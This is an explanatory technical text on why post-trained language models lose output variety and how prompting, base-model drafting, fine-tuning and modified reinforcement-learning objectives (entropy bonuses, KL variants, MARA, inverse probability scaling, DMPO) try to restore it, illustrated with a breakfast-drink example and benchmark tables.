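A generator with zero entropy always gives the same reply, but that reply can list several answers with their probabilities. If the reply is "coffee 50 percent, tea 30, juice 20" and those match the human proportions, a program can draw a drink at random using those probabilities and reproduce the human distribution exactly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a prompt that asks for, for example, five responses, each with its probability.

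Their argument begins with the people who rate texts for preference training. If raters favour familiar text, the reward contains a bonus for typicality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

The optimal policy under a KL penalty then favours better answers and also raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, that power is 2, so the relative probabilities of equally good answers change as if the temperature were 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus in 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

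The bias seems real, but it can't explain the whole collapse. On a poetry task, the average embedding distance fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. About 70 percent of the drop therefore came before preference training.

With the new prompt, the same model stayed at about 30 percent throughout and kept 66.8 percent of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 23.8 percent for ordinary prompts. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of poems at 1.90 with ordinary prompts, 2.07 when the prompt asked for several poems, and 2.39 when it also asked for their probabilities. For jokes the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all the gain came from asking for several jokes.

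Zhang and colleagues also used the method to produce training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, another model solved them, and three small models learned from the results. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

| How the generator received the request | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 32.8 |
| One question at a time | 30.6 |
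| Five questions in a list | 34.3 |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1 |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5 |

Training on questions requested one at a time made the models worse than no extra training. Training on questions requested as a plain list achieved over half the gain of the best method.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. Models listed as many answers as possible to simple questions, and coverage was the share of valid answers that appeared. With 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent. For GPT-4o, it lowered coverage from 92.8 to 87.2 percent. But coverage doesn't measure proportions, which is where stated probabilities should help most. A plain list with coffee, tea and juice once each has full coverage, but it makes them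 equally common and so has more entropy than the human answers.

The evidence on proportions is encouraging but indirect. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, though people asked to name a state might answer differently. A closer test used recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Models playing the potential donor gave amounts more like the human ones when they listed several replies with probabilities. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on such conversations, though its language remained more complex than people's. Users can also ask for only responses with a probability below some threshold, which increases variety further but deliberately makes rare answers too common.

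### Attributes and personas

The developer can also supply the variety by changing the prompt each time. If half of the prompts specify coffee, 30 percent tea and 20 percent juice, even a deterministic generator returns the drinks in the right proportions. The same method works for attributes such as topic, length or the writer's age. The developer needs a good estimate of how common each attribute, and each combination of attributes, is among people. As with the bank's fraud messages, the method corrects only what the developer specifies.

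In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) tested several such prompts with GPT-4o. They measured the average similarity between the embeddings of generated texts, where lower means more varied. For school mathematics problems, the similarity was 0.43 with repeated identical requests, 0.35 when GPT-4o wrote several problems in one response, and 0.31, the same as a base model, when it wrote each problem as a different *persona*, an invented character. But the personas mostly changed the story around each problem and not the mathematics, and the similarity measure did not distinguish between the two. Choosing the examples in the prompt at random raised the similarity to 0.46.

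SimpleStrat has the model first divide the possible answers into groups and then answer from each group. This works for short answers, where the groups are easy to name, but is harder to apply to whole documents.

### Drafting with a base model

If post-training removed the variety, another option is to use the base model, the version from before post-training. Base models follow instructions poorly and make more mistakes, so BARE, a method from Zhu and colleagues, uses them only for the first draft. It gives a base model three examples and has it write a new one. A post-trained model then corrects and improves the draft, with instructions to keep the idea.

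Base-model drafts were more varied than the post-trained model's on three of four tasks, even though the base model sampled at a lower temperature. On the fourth, a programming task, the base model copied phrases from its examples. When the models chose which of 20 online discussion groups to write messages for, the base model missed one group and the post-trained model missed at least six. Refining the drafts barely changed how similar the texts were to each other.

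To test the data, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on 1,000 generated mathematics problems from each source. The table shows its accuracy on 500 problems from GSM8K:

| Source of the training problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8 |
| Post-trained Llama 70B | 17.8 |
| Base Llama 70B | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.4 |
| Post-trained Llama drafts, refined by GPT-4o | 30.8 |
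| Base Llama drafts, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8 |

The last two rows separate the effect of the base model from that of having two steps. Adding a second step improves on GPT-4o alone by 8.4 points, and using the base model adds another 5. With 500 test problems, chance could produce a 5-point difference, but the difference was similar when a Llama refiner replaced GPT-4o. On one question-answering task, the all-Llama version of BARE did no better than the post-trained model alone.

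The quality measure in these experiments is itself biased. A judge model had to pick the worst of four texts, one generated and three written by humans. Random guessing would miss the generated text 75 percent of the time, but on some data sets the judge missed it more often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it mistook unusual human texts for the generated one. A refiner trained to score well with such a judge would remove the rare material that the base model was meant to supply.

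### Whether the loss is permanent

In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how the model generates text at inference time cannot by itself fix the collapse. They base this on the test in which the Think models answered without reasoning first. Variety returned only slightly, and only on two tasks. Average embedding distance rose by 0.046 on story prompts and by 0.025 on instructions with checkable requirements, where training had removed 0.153. They did not test asking the models for several answers at once or using drafts from the base model.

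Zhang and colleagues' poetry results show that a prompt can restore much of the variety, so the conclusion is too broad if it covers every inference-time method. It is better supported if it is only about recovering the original distribution, because no method here has recovered the base model's proportions across a range of tasks, and the prompts tested on poetry still left a third of the variety missing. Drafting with a base model avoids the problem but doesn't repair the post-trained model, and many companies don't release their base models.

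Fine-tuning on human answers goes further. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, Σ π(y)². This is 0.38 for the human breakfast answers and 0.50 for those generated at temperature 0.5. Dividing the generator's figure by the human one gives 1.3, and any ratio above 1 means too little variety. They fine-tuned four post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on responses to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1. On programming problems, using a similarity-based version of the measure, the models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. Some had been more varied than human programmers, so a method that always adds variety would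 have moved them further from the human level.

They also prove that the gap between the two chances is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence in nats, so a model that fits human answers closely must have nearly the right variety. As with entropy, the right ratio doesn't prove a match. For example, the breakfast generator with reversed preferences has a ratio of exactly 1. Fine-tuning on human answers can also correct the proportions, but it needs some of the human text that the generated text was supposed to replace.

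## Can reinforcement learning be changed so that it preserves variety?

Prompts, decoding rules and base-model drafts work around a model that has already lost variety, but the reinforcement learning itself can also be changed. Some methods slow the fall in entropy, some change the reward so that it is highest for a varied policy, and some train the model towards a distribution the developer chooses. Raising entropy is not enough to match human text. If coffee, tea and juice each had a share of one third, the breakfast answers would have 1.58 bits of entropy, more than the human 1.49, but they would still differ from the human answers by a forward KL of 0.10 bits.

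### Entropy bonuses and stronger KL penalties

The oldest remedy adds the policy's entropy to the objective:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π)

Here α sets the size of the bonus and H is in nats. In the simplified policy with one score per answer, an update now changes the score of answer a by

η π(a) [A(a) + α (surprisal of a − H)]

The bonus thus raises the scores of answers whose surprisal is above the current entropy and lowers the rest. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), so, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, a weak bonus allows the same collapse as a weak KL penalty. At α = 0.01, the breakfast generator would answer "coffee" 99.99 percent of the time. At α = 0.1, it would answer "coffee" 58 percent of the time, and "tea" and "juice" 21 percent each. Tea and juice earn the same reward, so they are equally common at every α, and no setting gives the human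 proportions.

An entropy bonus can also favour the wrong kind of variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to move through a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early in training but ended up choosing the one with 35 routes nearly every time. A policy spread evenly over all 42 routes would still reach that goal 83 percent of the time. Text is similar, since some answers can be worded in many more ways than others.

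Adding a bonus to expected reward changes the objective, and when rewards are equal, the new optimum is an even spread over routes. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever bonus is added. Their experiment does show that training can fail to reach this optimum.

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model's proportions, including its higher probability for tea than for juice, but reduces reward. In practice the penalty has not reliably preserved variety, as Kirk and colleagues found with summaries.

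The way software applies the penalty may be part of the reason. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that GRPO usually penalizes each token separately. But an early token also affects which tokens follow, and the usual gradient ignores the penalties that those later tokens will incur. Their correction includes them in the advantage of token t:

A′ₜ = A − β Σ_{j ≥ t} ln [π(yⱼ | …) / π_ref(yⱼ | …)]

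A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the correction solved 45.2 percent of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 22.0 percent with the usual penalty and 27.5 percent with no penalty. The corrected run also kept higher entropy. However, a 4-billion-parameter model did better on the same problems with the usual penalty (50.9 percent) than with the correction (42.2 percent).

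### Clipping and high-covariance tokens

Training often makes several updates from one batch of sampled outputs. To stop these updates from going too far, PPO and GRPO track the ratio w between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. The objective for a token with advantage A is

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" keeps w between the two bounds and ε is usually 0.2. Once the probability of a well-rewarded token has risen by 20 percent, the gradient for that token is zero. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise to only about 0.012 per batch. A token at 0.9 cannot rise by 20 percent in any case, so the upper bound never restrains it.

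DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, raises the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token's probability needs about 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the original limit, and about 16 under the new one. Rewarding rare tokens raises entropy, so letting their probabilities rise faster counteracts entropy collapse.

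Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, object that a uniformly higher bound also loosens the limit on common tokens, so that a token with probability 0.7 could reach 0.90 in one batch instead of 0.84. Their upper bound is loose for rare tokens and tight for common ones, and entropy rose steadily in training runs that used it. A lower bound built in the same way made entropy fall, because it let training suppress rare tokens further. They combine the two bounds to make entropy follow a schedule. All three schedules they propose end by reducing entropy, in one case towards a fifth of its starting value.

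Cui and colleagues linked falling entropy to the covariance between probability and advantage, and their methods target the tokens that contribute most to that covariance. For each token, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. A small share of tokens, such as likely tokens in well-rewarded answers, have very large products. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the largest products.

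Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training methods, including Clip-Cov, in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. Clip-Cov's solutions to a set of optimization puzzles had an average quality of 41.3 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.3 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for GRPO. These scores measure the quality of the answers and give little information about their variety.

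Clipping and covariance limits change the size of the updates, but training still maximizes expected reward. If each update multiplies the odds of coffee by 1.1, the breakfast generator goes from 50 to 99 percent coffee in 49 updates. If a limit reduces the factor to 1.05, the same change takes 95 updates, and the policy still approaches a single answer. Slowing the process is more useful with verifiable rewards, where every mixture of correct answers is optimal. A run that stops early can then keep several correct answers, although the objective provides no incentive to bring back any that have become rare.

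### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum itself is varied. Under a KL penalty, two outputs are equally probable at the optimum when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)]

The output that is rarer under the reference model needs a higher reward, by an amount that anyone with access to the reference model can compute. *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA) adjusts the rewards in each batch to meet this condition:

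1. Choose a threshold τ, and call every output with a reward of at least τ good.
2. Among the good outputs, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Give each good output y the reward r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards unchanged.
4. Train with these rewards and the usual KL penalty.

The optimal probability of an output is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r̄(y)/β). For a good output, inserting the new reward gives

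π_ref(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all good outputs are equally probable. In the breakfast example, let τ be 0.9 and β be 0.1. Coffee is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0, while tea gets 1.051 and juice 1.092. Each drink ends up with one third of the answers.

MARA is closely related to an entropy bonus, but it applies the bonus only to good outputs. For every good output, the new reward minus the KL penalty equals a constant minus β ln π(y). Bad outputs get no such bonus, so the policy gains nothing by spreading probability over them. The drawback is that differences in reward above the threshold no longer matter.

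GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the required format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the runs without MARA collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the original model was already more likely to produce. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. MARA worked with both forward and reverse KL penalties.

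An even split was the right answer to that request. But if people asked to pick 1 or 2 chose "1" 60 percent of the time, the same training would move the model away from the human distribution.

A second experiment used open-ended requests, for which no program can check the answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted the highest-scoring part of each batch as good. RLOO, one of their baselines, is a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. The table shows results on a separate test set, with rewards from a different reward model:

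| Model | Test reward | Variety of n-grams | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but it did not improve variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, which stayed below its level before training. The number of functionally distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a gain that is hard to attribute to chance.

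One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of whole texts, regardless of their meaning. If there were ten ways to order coffee and one way to order tea, and all eleven texts were equally likely, 91 percent of the answers would order coffee.

### Inverse probability scaling

When two answers are equally good, an ordinary policy gradient gives the more common one the larger update. Sinha and colleagues cancel this advantage by dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, and treat the divisor as a fixed number during the update. The average scaled reward is then Σ π(b) r(b)/π(b) = Σ r(b), and the score of answer a changes by

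η π(a) [r(a)/π(a) − Σ r(b)] = η [r(a) − π(a) Σ r(b)]

This is zero when π(a) = r(a) / Σ r(b), so each answer's share becomes proportional to its reward. The update is the same as maximum-likelihood training on data with those proportions. Two correct answers with a reward of 1 therefore become equally common. The breakfast answers would match the human proportions only if their rewards were in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, so the developer would have to know those proportions already.

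The table shows where the different objectives lead in the breakfast example:

| Objective | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Entropy (bits) | Forward KL from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| Reward with entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| MARA, τ = 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.10 |
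| Inverse probability scaling | 0.357 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 1.58 | 0.08 |

The entropy bonus comes closest to the human distribution in this example, but only because a strength of 0.1 suits these rewards. At 0.01, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty both produce almost nothing but coffee, while the results for MARA and inverse probability scaling don't change. These two methods are therefore much less likely to cause a collapse, but they raise entropy above the human level and nearly remove the human preference for coffee.

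In practice, the method estimates an answer's probability from its share of the group sampled for a prompt. Suppose that in a group of 16 equally good answers, 12 are coffee, 3 are tea and 1 is juice. The scaled reward is 1.3 for each coffee, 5.3 for each tea and 16 for the juice. Such large rewards make training unstable, so the method limits them by setting a minimum probability. A minimum of 0.2 would reduce the tea and juice rewards to 5. An answer that isn't in the group gets no reward, and an answer with a probability of 2 percent under the policy will be missing from 72 percent of groups of 16.

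The method also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome. Sixteen different stories each have a share of 1/16, so the scaling would be the same for all of them, even if they all ended at the same wedding party.

Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers and a known complete list of them. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained model:

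| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large, though the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 percent as the group size and the minimum probability varied, and the main comparison uses the best of the 15 combinations. In the two-goal grid, the policy trained with this method continued to reach both goals about equally often, but it still settled on a few routes to each. The equivalent in text would be varied answers in fixed wording.

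### Distributional control

None of these rewards contains information about how often people give each answer. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), let the developer state such proportions directly. The developer chooses features φᵢ, such as whether a text mentions coffee, and a desired average for each. Many distributions have those averages, and the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model a:

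p(y) ∝ a(y) exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y))

It first finds the numbers λᵢ that produce the desired averages. It then trains a policy π to minimize the forward KL from p, using a policy gradient that weights each sampled text y by p(y)/π(y). This weight replaces the reward, and it shrinks as the policy becomes more likely to produce that text.

Suppose the original model is the breakfast generator in which reward training has raised coffee to 73 percent. If the developer states that half of the answers should be coffee, λ is −1 and the shares of coffee, tea and juice become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which match the human distribution. This works because the training left tea and juice in their human ratio of 3 to 2. If it had changed that ratio, the developer would have to state the share of tea too.

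In one experiment, only about 7 percent of the biographies written by a version of GPT-2 were about women. Training it toward a target of 50 percent raised the share to about 36 percent. Like prompts that specify attributes, the method corrects only what the developer specifies.

### Matching within a group

The main proposal of Li and colleagues is *Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization* (DMPO), which builds its target from the rewards of each sampled group. For G answers with rewards rᵢ, the target shares are

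pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

The policy's own shares qᵢ have the same form, with each answer's average log-probability per token in place of rᵢ/α. Training then adds a penalty for the difference between the two to the usual GRPO loss:

(λ/G) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The target depends only on the rewards. With α = 1, near the middle of the recommended range, it would give coffee 36 percent, and tea and juice 32 percent each.

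The policy may not follow even that target, because qᵢ is based on an average per token. Li and colleagues say that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but this doesn't follow for texts longer than one token. If two 400-token answers have rewards that differ by 0.1, a perfect match at α = 1 requires their average log-probabilities per token to differ by 0.1. Over the whole text, the difference is 40 nats, which makes the better answer about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as probable and the policy nearly deterministic.

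The experiments used hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each solution relative to one from a conventional solver. DMPO scored 43.9 percent on text problems, compared with 40.1 for GRPO, and 43.1 percent on problems with images, compared with 38.4. It averaged 44.5 percent on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5 for GRPO. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as confident reasoning that remains diverse in structure, but the higher scores alone don't show that the solutions were more varied. The results are stronger evidence that DMPO finds good answers than that it preserves a distribution.

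### Penalizing changes only among correct answers

A normal KL penalty grows as a policy becomes more accurate. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.30 and by a rare one with probability 0.02. A policy that is always right and keeps the 15-to-1 ratio between the methods has a KL divergence of 1.64 bits from the original model. A policy that always uses the common method has a divergence of 1.74 bits. Nearly all of the second policy's penalty comes from its accuracy, and only 0.09 bits come from losing the rare method.

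Huang and colleagues propose a *conditional KL* penalty that removes the charge for accuracy. Let π⁺ be the policy's distribution over correct answers only, which is π(y)/ρ for a correct answer when ρ is the policy's accuracy. The objective becomes

ρ − β D(π⁺ ‖ π_ref⁺)

The penalty is now zero for the accurate policy that uses both methods and 0.09 bits for the policy that lost the rare method. For any β above zero, the optimal policy is perfectly accurate and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would limit accuracy on this problem to 56 percent.

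To estimate the penalty, training compares the correct answers in a group with one another:

1. For each correct answer, compute d = ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)], which measures how much its probability has grown.
2. Subtract the average d of the correct answers in the group.
3. Reduce the answer's reward by β times the result. Wrong answers get no penalty, and neither does a correct answer that is the only one in its group.

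If the common method's probability has grown from 0.30 to 0.90 and the rare one's from 0.02 to 0.03, the values of d are 1.10 and 0.41. In a group with one correct answer of each kind and β = 1, the common method's reward falls from 1 to 0.65 and the rare one's rises from 1 to 1.35. If both probabilities had tripled, neither reward would change.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for up to 20 passes through the data. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. Runs without any penalty did best on problems like the training set but collapsed on much harder ones. The conditional penalty didn't preserve the proportions perfectly, which Huang and colleagues attribute to all answers sharing the same parameters.

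Of the approaches that start from rewards, this one is the most likely to keep human proportions, because its target comes from the reference model rather than an even spread. A base model used as the reference may give correct methods in roughly the human proportions, but a model that supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed would pass on its narrow range. The penalty also requires rewards of 1 or 0, and it still lets training remove the mistakes that a faithful sample of human answers would contain.

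### Leaving entropy alone

Keeping entropy high can make a model worse at solving problems. Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL penalties on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL generally worked better. With one way of estimating the penalty, it did better on five of six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, for instance, the model solved 32.2 percent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts with reverse KL, compared with 22.3 percent with forward KL. They think the likely reason is that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics, though they didn't test this separately.

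In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let entropy fall unless learning also stops. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. They argue that entropy should decline as a model becomes confident in useful behaviour, and that an entropy bonus from the start could interfere with what the model has just learned. Their system therefore looks for a collapse by comparing moving averages over a window of updates. It intervenes only if several checks in a row show that entropy has dropped by more than a set amount while the score for correct answers has barely changed.

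After entropy collapsed, the system went back to an earlier checkpoint, increased the entropy bonus and lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy recovered, and the model did better on validation questions than in the original run. This suggests that the model had originally stopped exploring before it had learned all it could. But the resumed run was only five steps long and changed the learning rate as well as the bonus, so the bonus may not account for all of the improvement.

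The same rule would be a poor safeguard for a generator of human-like data. As reward training makes the breakfast generator answer "coffee" more often, its average reward rises from 0.95 to 1.00. A monitor that could detect this small rise would classify the falling entropy as successful learning, even as tea and juice disappeared from the answers.
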